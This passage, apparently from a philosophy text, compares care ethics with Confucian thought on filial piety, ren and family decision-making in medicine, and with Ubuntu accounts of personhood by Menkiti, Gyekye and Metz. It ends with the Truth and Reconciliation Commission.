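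He points out that sons must usually serve their parents whether or not the parents deserve it. Remonstrance must be gentle and must generally stop when it causes bad feeling, so it fails with the stubborn parents who need it most. Shun, the model son, wept because his family didn't love him. They had tried to burn him on a roof and bury him in a well. The philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentaries shaped later Confucian education, hoped Shun's story would teach sons that they can serve any parents. A son whose parents stay cruel is then likely to conclude that he hasn't tried hard enough.

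Sarkissian also discusses Kuang Zhang, whom everyone called unfilial. Kuang had demanded goodness from his father, who refused to see him again, and Kuang sent away his own wife and children. Sarkissian infers that, for Mencius, demanding goodness from a father may itself be unfilial. The passage does not require this inference. Mencius lists five kinds of unfilial conduct, asks whether Kuang has done any of them, and continues to treat him with courtesy. He seems to think that Kuang made a terrible mistake but that his neighbours have judged him too harshly. Zhu Xi's commentary on 4A18 quotes a scholar who says that protesting a wrong differs from demanding goodness. A daughter can object to a fraudulent claim without telling her father to become a better man, though he may not notice the difference.

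Defenders have other replies. Paul Goldin thinks the *Classic of Filial Piety* is the best evidence that filial piety wasn't meant to produce obedient subjects. Sarkissian answers, correctly, that no single passage could show this, but the same caution applies to any single story about Shun. Philip Ivanhoe and Sungwoo Um argue that filial piety responds to good parenting, so children don't owe it to parents who never cared for them. Sarkissian agrees with the moral judgement but denies that it describes the tradition. He seems to be right about most of the texts he quotes.

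A story in *Sayings from Kongzi's Home*, a later collection about Confucius, helps the defenders somewhat. Zengzi damages some melon plants, and his father knocks him unconscious with a heavy stick. When Zengzi wakes, he plays his zither to show his father he is unhurt. Confucius is furious with Zengzi. He says that Shun put up with a light stick but ran from a heavy one, and that a son who lets his father kill him makes his father a murderer. So a battered son may run away, but Confucius gives the father's guilt as the reason and hardly mentions that Zengzi might have died.

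Sarkissian's verdict that the tradition is "at best, ambivalent" therefore seems fair. He considers Xunzi the strongest voice on the other side, but comparatively minor in later Confucianism. Someone today can still prefer Xunzi to Zhu Xi, and many Confucians would. But they should admit that they are choosing the better part of a mixed tradition, and they may need to add that the child's own life matters too, which Xunzi leaves out.

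### Rulers as parents and families as patients

The same model supports intervention by rulers. Mencius calls the ruler "father and mother" of the people, and Xunzi compares the people to newborns. Lee (2021), in *Paternalistic Gratitude*, argues that early Confucians based the duty to obey a ruler on this analogy. A good ruler feeds and protects his subjects, and they obey him out of gratitude, as children obey their parents. On Lee's reading of the *Analects*, ministers may remonstrate with the ruler but ordinary people may not, because Confucius doubted that the people could understand policy.

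Liberals object that citizens are adults who can be grateful to a state without letting it think for them. Lee points out that the early texts limit what rulers may do. People need no education to know that they are hungry or in danger, and if the ruler fails them they may disobey him, emigrate, or welcome a better prince's invading army. But they can't advise him before he acts. A government that learns of its mistakes only when people flee will keep making them longer than one that lets people complain.

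Lee adds that a Confucian ruler does not demand thanks. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, the Chinese Communist Party ran a "Gratitude Education" campaign among survivors, and local dissidents were called ungrateful and faced political violence. Lee thinks the Party used Confucian language for its own purposes.

The philosopher Ruiping Fan has made the best-known Confucian case for family authority in medicine. His article *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997) contrasts two principles of autonomy. The Western principle gives a competent patient the final say, and Fan connects it with independence and the idea that a patient's good depends on what she wants. The East Asian principle gives the final say to the family, including the patient, who should decide together. Fan connects this principle with harmonious dependence and the idea that others can also recognise what is good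 for the patient. In a later article, Fan and Benfu Li defended hiding a grave diagnosis from a patient at the family's request.

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman has pancreatic cancer and her son asks the doctor not to tell her. Fan can argue that her illness happens to the whole family. Her children will nurse her, pay for much of her treatment and lose her, and they want to spare her the fear of dying. Many patients in her position would be glad to leave the decisions to their children.

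Liberals can accept much of this. A patient who wants her son to receive the news and make the choices can say so, and a doctor who does as she asks respects her autonomy. Fan's defenders might answer that asking her whether she wants to hear bad news tells her that there is some. Doctors can avoid this by asking every patient at the first appointment, before anyone knows the result. The main disagreement is over a patient who says she wants to know. She may have a sister she hasn't spoken to for years, and if her son keeps the news from her, she could die believing she still had time to call.

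Some objections come from within Chinese ethics. Daniel Fu-Chang Tsai, a Taiwanese physician, argues that Confucians see a person both as embedded in relationships and as someone who cultivates herself and makes moral choices, and that doctors should attend to both. Jing-Bao Nie's *Medical Ethics in China* (2011) shows that famous physicians in Chinese history told dying patients the truth, so concealment is less traditional than its defenders suppose. *Analects* 2.7 requires reverence for parents, and it is hard to see how a son reveres his mother by managing her treatment while everyone hides her diagnosis from her, even if he keeps her comfortable. Xunzi would let him override her wishes to keep her safe, but concealing an incurable cancer doesn't make her safer.

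### Are people more than their roles?

Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont think that talk of overriding an individual's wishes misdescribes Confucian ethics. According to Lee, they contrast the rights-bearing individual of Western theory, who is free first and then consents to obligations, with persons who are born into their roles, as a daughter is. Rosemont held that once we have listed all the roles someone lives, no separate self is left over, a claim that resembles the Ubuntu saying about persons. In a good family, children later find joy in caring for their parents because they are grateful for the care they received.

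Others, including Ivanhoe and Bryan Van Norden, read the early Confucians as virtue ethicists. On their view, *ren* and filial piety are traits of character. A person practises them in roles, but they belong to her rather than to the role, and she can take them from one role to another.

The example of the child at the well seems to support the virtue reading, because the passer-by has no role in the child's life. Ames and Rosemont could reply that the passer-by's alarm is only a sprout that grows into *ren* within a family. That is probably true for most people, but it doesn't explain why the passer-by should save a stranger's child. It would if being a fellow human also counted as a role, but then "role" would lose most of its meaning.

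The role reading better explains what the carer should do next. A man can't work out from compassion alone whether to correct his friend about his drinking once, every week or never, whereas Confucians give definite guidance on how friends, sons and ministers should speak. A virtue ethicist can reply that having a virtue includes knowing how to act in each role. If so, the two readings will often recommend the same conduct.

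The two readings differ more over whether someone can step back from a role and reject it. On the virtue reading, a daughter can ask whether a good person would keep obeying this father. Ames and Rosemont can reply that words such as "father" and "ruler" carry standards that a man can fail to meet. When a king asked whether a subject may kill his ruler, Mencius answered that the tyrant Zhou had been a mere fellow and no longer a ruler. But Mencius never says the same of Shun's father, who remained Shun's father even after trying to burn him alive.

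## Is Confucian benevolence a form of care ethics?

Some scholars read the early Confucian texts as an ethics of roles, and others read them as an ethics of virtue. In *The Confucian Concept of Jen and the Feminist Ethics of Care*, Li (1994) argued that Confucian ethics is a care ethics. (*Jen* is an older spelling of *ren*.) The claim is surprising because care ethics began by taking women's moral thinking seriously, and Confucian societies kept women subordinate for about two thousand years.

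Suppose a woman who gave birth six weeks ago tells a visitor that she is unhappy. A visitor who sees her first as a mother will probably ask how the baby is sleeping and offer to hold it for an hour. One who sees her first as an individual may find out that she misses her choir. If Li is right, Confucians and care ethicists would try to teach visitors to respond in much the same way, but his critics think they would teach different responses.

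### What ren and care have in common

Li relies on four resemblances between Confucian ethics and care ethics, the first being that neither models society on a contract. In social contract theories, self-interested individuals agree to respect one another's rights because everyone gains, and a person who violates nobody's rights has done all that morality requires. Confucians compare the ruler to a father, and Held's model is the tie between mothers and children. Neither relationship is a contract. This resemblance doesn't prove much, because people who believe that God appoints kings also reject the contract. The two family models also differ, since the Confucian one has a father in charge and Held's has a mother looking after a child.

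Li's next premise is that both sides make care the highest moral ideal. Confucius uses *ren* for both affection towards others and complete virtue. Li argues that nobody can have the complete virtue without the affection, and that this affection is best described as caring. Confucius says that *ren* is to *ai* others. Translators usually render *ai* as "love", but Li thinks it is milder, since a passer-by doesn't have to love the child at the well to save her.

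Confucian ethics and care ethics also both treat rules as flexible. Li points to Confucius's varying answers about *ren*, and to Mencius's remark that a gentleman need not keep his word so long as he does what is right. If an army invades while a man's old parents need him every day, no general rule can settle whether he should fight or stay at home. He will fail in one duty either way, but Li thinks he can still be a person of *ren* provided that he cares.

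Finally, both Confucian ethics and care ethics accept that people should care more for those close to them. Li says people would feel more obliged to help a neighbour even if a gift would do as much good far away, and he thinks this feeling is justified. He therefore denies that people should favour those close to them only because help is more efficient nearby.

These resemblances set both views apart from Kant and the utilitarians, but that doesn't make them the same view. Lambert (2016), in *Confucian Ethics and Care*, complains that Li counts altruism, kindness, charity and compassion as care, so that almost any moral theory would qualify as a care ethics. This is a fair criticism of the premise about the highest ideal, but less fair to the premise about closeness, since utilitarians, at least, don't think a man's father matters more than a stranger.

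### Making exceptions

The premise about rules is the easiest to attack. Plato made exceptions to rules too, as Star (2002) points out in *Do Confucians Really Care?*, but nobody calls Plato a care ethicist. He thought that a man who had promised to return a friend's weapons should keep them if the friend went mad, and in the *Euthyphro* people are shocked that a son is prosecuting his own father.

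Star adds that Confucians can make an exception to a rule without valuing the rule any less. Mencius would have a man grab his drowning sister-in-law by the hand, but presumably still expects them not to touch hands otherwise. Star says that care ethicists, by contrast, never thought moral importance lay in rules.

This looks like a difference in emphasis, since Noddings keeps ordinary rules of conduct and Confucius preferred some newer customs to older rites. Star thinks Confucians may be better at reforming a bad custom because customs matter to them, while carers may be better at helping the people who suffer under it in the meantime.

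### The person and the role

Star's more serious objection is that a Confucian sees people through their roles and the community's vocabulary of virtues, and so may miss a need that fits no role. A care ethicist attends to a particular person, whose needs may be unusual. Even Mencius, after describing the child at the well, turns immediately to the four sprouts of virtue and how to develop them, whereas parents who sit up with a sick child are not usually trying to become better people.

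Star illustrates the danger with fieldwork by the anthropologist Margery Wolf, whose *Beyond the Patrilineal Self* (1994) describes village life in rural China. Wolf was puzzled at first because it was the men who talked about the importance of relationships and complained that the women didn't understand them. She concluded that the men meant relationships between people of a certain status, governed by traditional rules, while the women meant relationships between people who had needs and weaknesses and could suffer. When one man was beating his wife severely, the village men felt unable to do anything because they thought they had to preserve his "face". The women could send an old woman whom the couple knew to humiliate him. The women understood the rules about propriety and face, Wolf says, but thought the wife's suffering mattered more.

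Wolf calls the men's outlook Confucian, but Star rightly warns against treating this case as direct evidence about Confucian ethics, because nobody has shown that the men were acting on Confucius's teaching. Confucius expected friends to correct each other, so he might well have condemned the men. The women didn't ignore status either, since an old woman could probably shame the husband in a way that a girl of twenty could not. The case still shows how thinking in roles can go wrong. The men were protecting a relationship, but they considered the husband's place in the village and not his wife's injuries.

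The objection works best against Rosemont's view that a person is nothing more than her roles. If that were true, Star argues, a child would have no reason to prefer her own father to another man who was an equally good father.

The philosopher Sin yee Chan tried to give more weight to the individual. She distinguished weak particularity, on which a person is special because of her combination of qualities, from strong particularity, on which she matters in herself and not even an exact copy could replace her. Chan hoped to find strong particularity in the early Confucians, but admitted that she had only indirect evidence. For example, when his student Yan Yuan died, Confucius regretted that he had been prevented from treating him as a son, though Yan Yuan had treated him as a father. Star replies that Confucius was still thinking in terms of roles and had only replaced "student" with "son".

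That reply is too quick. Confucius had many students, and something about this one must have moved him before he used the word "son". Lambert mentions another passage in which Confucius answers the same question differently for different students, apparently because their temperaments differ. He could not have done that if he saw only their role. Star finally argues that an ethics consists of what its followers make explicit, whatever they do in practice. This is a reasonable way to classify theories, but it doesn't show that Confucians fail to care, and Star accepts that many of them surely cared.

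Lambert also doubts that care must respond to what is unique about someone. Nurses often follow routines, and a nurse who turns every patient at the same hours is still caring for them. So unless we accept Rosemont's view, the difference Star identifies is mainly in where a carer starts.

### Distance and respect

Li says little about the norms that give each role its form, which Confucians call *li*. Herr (2003), in *Is Confucianism Compatible with Care Ethics?*, thinks this omission makes *ren* look more like care than it is. A Confucian has to express *ren* through *li*, which usually requires what Herr calls "a certain deferential distance". In Confucian cultures, for example, custom forbids a father and son to drink or smoke together face to face. Care ethicists, as Herr reads them, want the carer to remove emotional barriers and almost become the other person's alter ego.

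Herr exaggerates the contrast, as she partly admits. She grants that people may need some distance even in intimate relationships, that care ethicists may have valued intimacy too highly, and that Confucians could make *li* more equal and more expressive. Some feminists also insist on distance. Jean Grimshaw argued that a carer who can't tell herself apart from the other person will see only a projection of herself. Care ethicists have no reason to object when a daughter keeps some distance from her father by knocking before she enters his room.

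Herr's point about ending a relationship is harder to answer. Noddings describes a woman who sides with her racist father and brother against people whose cause she thinks is just, because her family has cared for her. Herr says that Noddings could let the woman leave them if they had never cared for her, but that a Confucian child must go on serving even parents who gave her no care. Some modern Confucians disagree, as the debate over Shun's murderous family showed. On Herr's reading, which fits most of the old texts, the two views differ in kind because Noddings values the relationship for the care in it, while the Confucian child's duty doesn't depend on care.

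Luo (2021), in *Integrating Care and Respect*, explains the distance more favourably, as a result of respect. In Luo's view, the central Confucian ideas of filial piety, *ren*, *li* and the gentleman all combine care with respect, much as Kant balanced love with respect. Confucius includes respect among the virtues that make up *ren*. Mencius uses *ren* more narrowly to mean care, so he pairs it with *yi*, which Luo takes to mean respect in this context. Mencius says that feeding a man without loving him treats him like a pig, and that loving him without respecting him treats him like a pet.

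Luo and Li draw different lessons from a story in Mencius. Zengzi served his father meat and wine, asked him who should have the leftovers, and always said yes when his father asked whether any food remained. Li thinks Zengzi said yes even when there was none, and so counts the answer as a kind lie and as evidence that Confucians bend rules. But Mencius doesn't say that the food had run out. Luo focuses on Zengzi's question, which left the decision about the leftovers to his father. When Zengzi grew old, his own son fed him but never asked who should have the leftovers. Luo's reading is better because Mencius complains that the son nourished only Zengzi's mouth and body.

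If Luo is right, *ren* includes respect, which Darwall would keep separate from care, and Li's thesis is incomplete rather than false. But not all of this respect is the kind that liberals think everyone deserves equally. Luo argues that sick people need respect as well as care, and cites the doctors and nurses who still called Ronald Reagan "Mr. President" when they treated him after he was shot. They were respecting his office, and a Confucian father receives similar respect for being a father.

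Luo's other main case does concern a man with no office. In an ancient story, a starving man refused food because the person giving it away had shouted rudely at him, and he died. Care ethicists can learn from this as easily as Confucians can, and Engster already treats respect as part of good care.

### Women and the benevolent gentleman

Yuan (2002), in *Ethics of Care and Concept of Jen*, accepts that *ren* and care are alike, and thinks this counts against both. Confucius says that some gentlemen lack *ren* but no "small man" has it, and elsewhere he groups women with small men as hard to deal with. Yuan infers that he never meant women to aspire to *ren*. Later Confucians gave women separate virtues, such as the Threefold Obedience, which required a woman to obey her father, then her husband, and, if widowed, her son.

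Li blames the philosopher Dong Zhongshu (179–104 BCE), who used a theory about two cosmic forces, yin and yang, to argue that husbands should dominate wives. Li thinks Confucians can return to the ideas of Confucius and Mencius, who said little about women. He also compares later Confucians with the ancient Athenians, who believed in democracy but excluded slaves. He says that letting slaves vote would have applied the same principle to more people.

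The comparison works for *ren* as concern for others, which Confucians can extend to women without changing what it means. It works less well for roles, because the Athenians left slaves out, whereas later Confucians gave the wife a role that required obedience. Including her more fully in that role would only require more obedience of her. Confucians would have to change the role itself, as Rosenlee (2014) proposes in *Why Care?* by combining *ren* and filial piety with feminist demands for equality.

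Yuan criticizes care ethics on the grounds that an ethics can be feminine, valuing what women have traditionally done, without being feminist. This is the old worry about carers being exploited, which Tronto and others have tried to answer. It gives feminists a reason to be suspicious of both traditions, but it doesn't show that *ren* and care are different.

### Care by example

Lambert compares Confucian ethics with Noddings's account in more detail and finds that motivational displacement is not central to Confucian ethics. Noddings's example is a mathematics teacher who follows a pupil's work so closely that she can almost feel the pencil in her own hand. Confucius, by contrast, refused to continue with a student who, when shown one corner of a subject, could not work out the other three. People in the *Analects* also act from duty, shame, reverence and the wish to improve themselves,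 and Confucius thinks a good person should detest certain people.

Lambert still thinks the Confucian texts can suggest a new conception of care, in which mentors care for others by setting an example. An older brother who copes well with bullies at school shows a younger one how to cope. A new father may start watching his language because he wants his child to speak well. Such a carer needs to know how the social world works but can know less about the other person's mind, which Lambert thinks reduces the risk of oppressive guesswork. Other people can benefit too, as when a father coaches a football team for his son's sake and the whole team learns from him.

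But Lambert also says that the mentor may ignore the learner's response without oppressing him, so long as the mentoring equips him with skills he needs. That is plausible for a boy who hates practising scales, but much less so for a nineteen-year-old who wants to be a cook and whose father, a surgeon, is showing him how to be a surgeon. The father may not have to guess much about what his son is thinking, but he has still assumed that his son should enter the profession. Noddings would expect him to notice that his son isn't taking it as care. So Lambert's mentor and Noddings's carer, at least, also differ in kind over whether the cared-for's response can show that the care has failed.

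### What remains in dispute

Li reassessed the debate in a 2022 article, *The Confucian Ren and Care Debate*, and again in a lecture that the Berggruen Institute's *Confucian Ren and Care* (2024) summarises. In the lecture, he named three things that the two ethics share: an emphasis on emotion, a view of people as existing in relationships, and care by degrees. He did not list looseness about rules, which took up much of the 1994 article. He also said that he wanted to use ideas about care to interpret *ren*, not to equate the two ethics completely.

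Li's 2023 book takes a similar position. Angle (2025), in *Reshaping Confucianism*, quotes its statement that *ren* as a comprehensive virtue "is rooted in care as a specific virtue". This is easier to defend than the claim that Confucian ethics is a care ethics, and it is close to what Star was willing to accept in 2002, when he suggested calling Confucian ethics a "care-originating" virtue ethics. Sun, in *Relationship between Confucian Ethics and Care Ethics*, rejects both labels and prefers to class Confucian ethics and care ethics together as relation ethics.

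Two prominent care ethicists, Held and Noddings, are not convinced that Confucian benevolence is a form of care ethics. According to the Berggruen Institute, Held objects that "care" belongs to feminist philosophy and that Confucians shouldn't borrow it. This objection is weak, because people cared for one another and thought about it long before feminists wrote on the subject. Noddings argued in 2010 that care exists only between people who are already in a relationship. Li answered that Confucians do better because they extend care to other people's parents and children. Lambert thinks Noddings had already addressed most of this difference by adding concern for people one will never meet.

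A visitor who knows only that the unhappy woman has a six-week-old baby does well to see her first as a mother, because most people with a baby that young need sleep. The role gives the visitor a sensible first guess, which the woman can correct by mentioning the choir. Thinking in roles also draws attention to other people. An aunt who sees the woman who wants to end contact as a daughter will immediately think of the woman's mother, but a friend who sees her only as an individual might not.

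The order matters more when the woman's account contradicts what the role leads the aunt to expect. If the woman says her mother used to lock her out at night, an aunt who still thinks mainly about what daughters owe their mothers will take this as an excuse. Confucius adjusted his advice to each student, so a Confucian aunt can listen too. But on the stricter readings of the tradition, she would have to help her niece keep serving the mother, whereas a care ethicist could help her leave.

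## Ubuntu: care as sharing a life with others

The Confucian aunt and the care ethicist may disagree about whether to help the niece leave, but both ask what one person owes another. Ubuntu thinkers also ask whether people belong together, meaning they think of themselves as "we" and do things jointly. Many of them would say that a woman who breaks with her mother loses something of her own, so anyone who cares about her has a reason to keep the break from becoming permanent. They disagree about how much this reason should count if she wants a permanent break.

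### What the saying means

The Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa, have a saying, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". In a chapter of *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (Ukpokolo, 2017), Metz finds two claims in this saying. One is that people depend on others to become who they are. The other is about what they should become, because "person" is also a term of praise, rather like the Yiddish *mensch*. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, explained that someone with ubuntu is generous, hospitable and compassionate, and in effect tells other people, "My humanity is caught up, is inextricably bound up in yours."

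Few people would dispute the first claim. A girl learns from those around her how to speak, what is funny and what she ought to be ashamed of. In *Person and community in African thought*, Gyekye (2002) quotes a maxim of the Akan people of Ghana that a person is not a palm tree and so can't be self-sufficient. But the second claim doesn't follow from the first. A swindler was also shaped by the people who taught him his trade, and that doesn't show that he owes them generosity.

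The way people talk gives the second claim some independent support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, former Zambian president Kenneth Kaunda praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person". He explained that people achieve personhood, and that they deserve more credit the more of it they achieve. The Akan likewise say that a cruel or selfish man is not a person. People who talk like this are plainly holding one another to a standard, though this doesn't establish who sets it.

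### Menkiti and Gyekye

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti thought that the community sets the standard for personhood and decides who has met it. Gyekye, who disagrees, quotes Menkiti's 1984 essay as saying that in the African view "it is the community which defines the person as person", and no fixed quality such as reason or memory can do this. Menkiti held that people acquire personhood gradually by carrying out the obligations of their positions in life, and that some fail. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals* quotes him describing the community as "a thoroughly fused collective 'we'", which is more than a collection of individuals. In a later essay, *Community, Communism, Communitarianism*, he put the idea more mildly, picturing people as parts that strive to complete themselves.

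Menkiti offered two pieces of evidence that young children are not yet persons. English speakers may call a baby "it", and African societies hold elaborate funerals for the old but mourn a dead child with little ceremony. Gyekye, who was Ghanaian, rebuts both. Akan speakers use the same pronoun for a baby, a dog and an old man, so by Menkiti's reasoning the old man would not be a person either. Old people who achieved little may also get simple funerals, and the Akan hold back their grief for a child because they fear that too much will make the mother infertile or drive the child too far away to be born again.

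In Gyekye's view, the community only partly makes people who they are. They also have reason, a capacity for virtue and the ability to choose, which the community develops but does not create. They can therefore examine what it has taught them and accept, amend or reject it. Gyekye points out that communal values change, so somebody must have questioned the old ones. He adds that people have rights because they have dignity, whether that comes from being children of God, as an Akan maxim says, or from being able to govern themselves, as Kant thought. He calls this position moderate communitarianism and contrasts it with a radical kind that he finds in Menkiti and in independence leaders such as Kwame Nkrumah and Léopold Senghor, who saw socialism as a continuation of African communal life and apparently left no room for individual rights.

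Part of this disagreement is about the word "person," which Menkiti uses as a title that people earn. Gyekye thinks every human being is a person from the start, though people can fail to earn social status. *Communitarianism in African Thought* similarly objects that Menkiti contrasts a man of middling importance with a powerful man without making clear why both can't be persons. Gyekye reports that the Akan also use "person" as praise, so he could probably accept Menkiti's use of it as an earned title.

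They still disagree about what someone has if the community never accepts her. In *Menkiti's Moral Man*, the philosopher Anthony Oyowe develops Menkiti's view that people become persons through "social incorporation". The Blog of the APA's review of the book, *What We Talk About When We Talk About Personhood* (2024), explains that the individual must meet certain obligations and the community must grant her personhood through its customs and rites. A woman could then meet all her obligations and still not become a person because her community refused to recognise her. Ikuenobe, in *Communal Social Architecture, Individual Capacities, and Menkiti's Personhood*, reports that Oyowe, though "a repentant critic" of Menkiti, still sees merit in the charges that Menkiti's conception is unfairly gendered and that it puts the community before the individual. If a village's rites honour only wives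 and mothers, an unmarried midwife who has delivered half its children may never fully count as a person.

Gyekye's view protects the midwife better, because under it the villagers can deny her honours but not her rights. Menkiti's idea may still help people judge themselves. The widower's elder son, who phoned every Sunday but never looked in the fridge, might take better care of his father if he asked himself whether he had been falling short as a person.

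### Metz's theory

Metz, an American-born philosopher who has worked in South Africa, wanted to turn Ubuntu into a principle that could compete with Kant's or the utilitarians'. He published his theory in 2007 and revised the article for Ukpokolo's collection. He begins with twelve moral judgements. Six are common among both Africans and Westerners, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money or to break a promise for a small gain. He thinks the other six are more common among Africans, but only as tendencies. These include that it is wrong to make policy by outvoting people instead of seeking consensus, to punish mainly for retribution, to distribute wealth by rights more than by need, and to fail to marry and have children.

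He then asks which of six principles suggested by writers on Ubuntu best explains all twelve. Probably the most popular is that an act is right if it develops one's own nature as a social being. Metz objects that, on this principle, a man who needs a kidney and could help people for decades if he got one would seem to have a reason to kill for it. The principle also gives the wrong explanation of ordinary kindness. The widower's daughter should drive him to the shop because it is good for him, not fundamentally because it makes her a better person.

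Metz prefers a principle based on Tutu's remark that social harmony is the greatest good. He takes harmony to combine two relationships, identity and solidarity. People share an identity when:

1. each thinks of herself as part of a "we";
2. the others also count her as part of it;
3. they have ends in common; and
4. they coordinate what they do to achieve those ends.

Solidarity, which Metz also calls good-will, means wishing other people well, believing they are worth helping, acting to help them for their own sake, and feeling glad when they do well and sorry when they do badly.

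Identity and solidarity can each exist without the other. Workers and managers may say "we" about their firm without much concern for one another. The members of the party that enforced apartheid shared an identity, so identity on its own can't be worth much. Metz also imagines two people in separate rooms who can't communicate, but who each keep pressing a button that brings the other some benefit, such as a tasty meal. They show solidarity without sharing an identity.

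Under Metz's 2007 principle, an act is right to the extent that it promotes shared identity based on good-will, and wrong to the extent that it fails to do this and makes division and ill-will more likely. If the aim is simply to produce as much harmony as possible, the principle could justify a mayor who unites a quarrelling town by framing an unpopular newcomer for a theft. Metz saw the general problem and proposed forbidding the use of division and ill-will as means to harmony.

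His later versions change the theory more deeply. In his 2022 book, *A Relational Moral Theory*, an act is right if and only if it respects individuals for their capacity to take part in harmonious relationships. This includes being able to receive friendship, so Kittay's daughter Sesha counts if others can befriend her. The newcomer also has this capacity, even if nobody in town likes him, so the mayor wrongs him by framing him, even if everyone else becomes friendlier as a result.

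### Does Ubuntu improve on care ethics?

Matutu (2023), in *COVID-19 and the Ethics of Care*, concludes that Ubuntu and care ethics "can safely be conflated", and CCCOnline's *The Political and Communal Dimensions of Care Ethics*, a textbook chapter, presents Ubuntu as a form of care ethics. Metz (2013), in *The western ethic of care or an Afro-communitarian ethic*, considers the two closely related but distinct. Both value relationships, take the family as a model and let people favour those close to them. He thinks solidarity is what care ethicists mean by care, but that Ubuntu adds identity, which they have mostly neglected.

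Metz describes a man who gives money anonymously to people whose troubles he understands and feels for. Metz thinks it would be better still if the man knew them, took pride in what they achieved and worked on something with them. Matutu's interviews in Zimbabwe suggest a similar difference. During the pandemic, hospitals kept relatives away from patients, and some interviewees felt that the rules stopped them from caring. Relatives could still send food or money, and nurses could treat the patient, but the relatives could not go through the illness with the patient.

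Metz also argues that identity explains some wrongs better than care does, such as tricking or forcing a wife for her own good. Suppose a woman is offered a job abroad that she applied for, and her husband deletes the email before she sees it because he believes, correctly, that she would be lonely there. A care ethicist might say that he is fooling himself about his motives, that she knows her own interests better, that she will be hurt when she finds out, or that he will do it again when he is wrong. Metz points out that each reply depends on facts that could have been different. Even if the husband means well, judges accurately, is never caught and never does it again, he still seems to have wronged her.

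On Metz's theory, the husband has shown solidarity, since he wished his wife well and acted for her sake. But he has failed to share a life with her. People who share a life pursue their ends together through voluntary and informed choices, and she had no choice about an offer she never saw. Metz explains a subtler wrong in the same way. A man may know his wife so well that he can tell what is good for her without asking, so he never asks. Her interests don't suffer, but she can reasonably object that he has stopped listening to her.

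This account convincingly explains what goes wrong in both marriages. Whether it improves on care ethics depends on which version of care ethics Metz compares it with. He builds his standard version from six elements: attention, sympathy, a wish for the other's good, a commitment to help, action likely to help, and an altruistic motive. He leaves out Kittay's requirement that the person cared for take up the act as care, and the respect that Engster has since made part of good care, either of which would count against the husband.

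Metz could reply that identity was part of Ubuntu from the start, whereas Kittay and Engster had to add something to care. But he can use identity to condemn the husband only because he specifies that people must share their life freely and knowingly, and many families have a strong sense of "we" without meeting that condition. Oyowe suspects that the theory is becoming more liberal. He argues in *Strange Bedfellows* that even if it were communal enough to count as Ubuntu, it could not make individual freedom valuable for its own sake.

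Metz's argument about exploitation is weaker. He thinks that abusing a wife who can't leave is worse than abusing one who can, but that both show the same lack of care. The first probably shows less care, because the husband is ignoring a greater vulnerability. Metz also admits that identity does not help carers who give too much of themselves. It may even make their situation worse, since a daughter who thinks of her family as "we" may find it harder to tell her brothers that it is their turn to help.

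### Ubuntu and Confucianism

Confucians also value belonging, and they have written about families for much longer. Bell and Metz (2011), in *Confucianism and Ubuntu*, find that both traditions make community central to a good life, expect people to do more for those close to them, and respect the old for their moral wisdom. They also find differences on each point, which they trace partly to the societies where the traditions began.

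Ubuntu writers often describe a person as belonging to a single community, which made sense where people expected to live and die in one village. Confucius and Mencius travelled between rival states, and Confucians have argued ever since about what to do when family and state make conflicting demands. Bell and Metz admit that they are simplifying, but the contrast is useful. A nurse whose mother and patients both need her on the same night will find more discussion of her problem in Confucian texts than in writing on Ubuntu.

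Ubuntu and Confucian thinkers also differ over politics. Many Ubuntu thinkers want decisions that everyone can accept. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu proposed a legislature without parties, whose members would adopt only what they all agreed on. Confucius thought that harmony makes something good out of differences, and that petty people seek sameness instead. His followers have tended to give more say to people with education and talent.

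Ubuntu thinkers ask more of people when a stranger arrives. Bell and Metz report that precolonial villages often gave visitors the best food, even taking it from family members. They find this hard to justify in Confucian terms, although Mencius did expect a passer-by to feel alarm for any child at a well. They think the same ideal could support help for refugees today. But a refugee who stays for years needs much more than a visitor who stays one night. Matutu quotes a Nguni proverb that a traveller's stomach is as small as a bird's kidney, but that reassurance applies mainly to short stays.

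Confucians and Ubuntu thinkers both expect people to become wiser with age, but for different reasons. Confucians emphasise a lifetime of study, while Ubuntu thinkers give more weight to skills that take years of living with others, such as settling quarrels and letting go of resentment. Bell and Metz think Confucians could learn from Ubuntu about forgiveness, because Confucians have favoured mediation in ordinary disputes but have not always extended it to terrible wrongs.

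This last difference would affect what a relative says to the woman who is estranged from her mother. On the stricter Confucian readings, she must keep serving a mother who locked her out at night. A relative who thinks in terms of Ubuntu would also hope for a reconciliation, but would ask something of the mother too, because both of them have to take part in repairing a shared life.

### Truth and reconciliation

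South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission is the most famous attempt to repair a shared life in the name of Ubuntu. The country's interim constitution had contained the phrase "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation". Parliament created the commission in 1995, after the end of apartheid, and Tutu chaired it. People who had committed political crimes could receive amnesty from prosecution and civil claims if they fully disclosed what they had done.

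Bell and Metz give two reasons for this approach. First, retribution would keep people apart. They ask what would happen to a family whose members punished every wrong. Second, people can't truly share a life unless they know how they have treated one another. The second reason seems better, and it explains why the law required applicants to tell the truth but not to apologise. It also fits the case of the deleted email, since the husband could hardly begin to make amends while his wife still thought nobody had offered her the job.

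Some victims' families thought they had to give up too much. The families of the murdered activists Steve Biko and Griffiths Mxenge joined a challenge to the amnesty law in the Constitutional Court, because it took away their right to see the killers tried or to sue them. They lost in 1996. A government that declines to prosecute a murderer still can't forgive him on behalf of the victim's family. Ubuntu thinkers ought to take the families' complaint seriously, because a community that values consensus had settled the matter over their objections.

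The anthropologist Richard Wilson did fieldwork in townships near Johannesburg and found that many people there wanted wrongdoers punished. He argued that leaders had used the language of ubuntu to make amnesty seem authentically African. The political theorist Mahmood Mamdani complained that the commission focused on killings and torture, which left out the millions of people apartheid had forced from their homes and the white people who had benefited from it. In 2003 the government gave victims a one-time payment of 30,000 rand each, much less than the commission had recommended. In Metz's terms, the new state invited victims to join a common "we" but showed them rather little solidarity.

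Bell and Metz think Ubuntu did more than Christianity or human rights to win over black South Africans. That is hard to establish, because Tutu was an archbishop and the outgoing government had pressed for amnesty in the negotiations that ended apartheid. The commission is therefore poor evidence of what Ubuntu alone requires. Its emphasis on disclosure is still a good guide for smaller quarrels. If the mother who locked her daughter out will not admit it, a relative who urges the daughter to forgive is asking her to rejoin a family that is lying about her.

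### Pressure to conform, and people whose communities reject them

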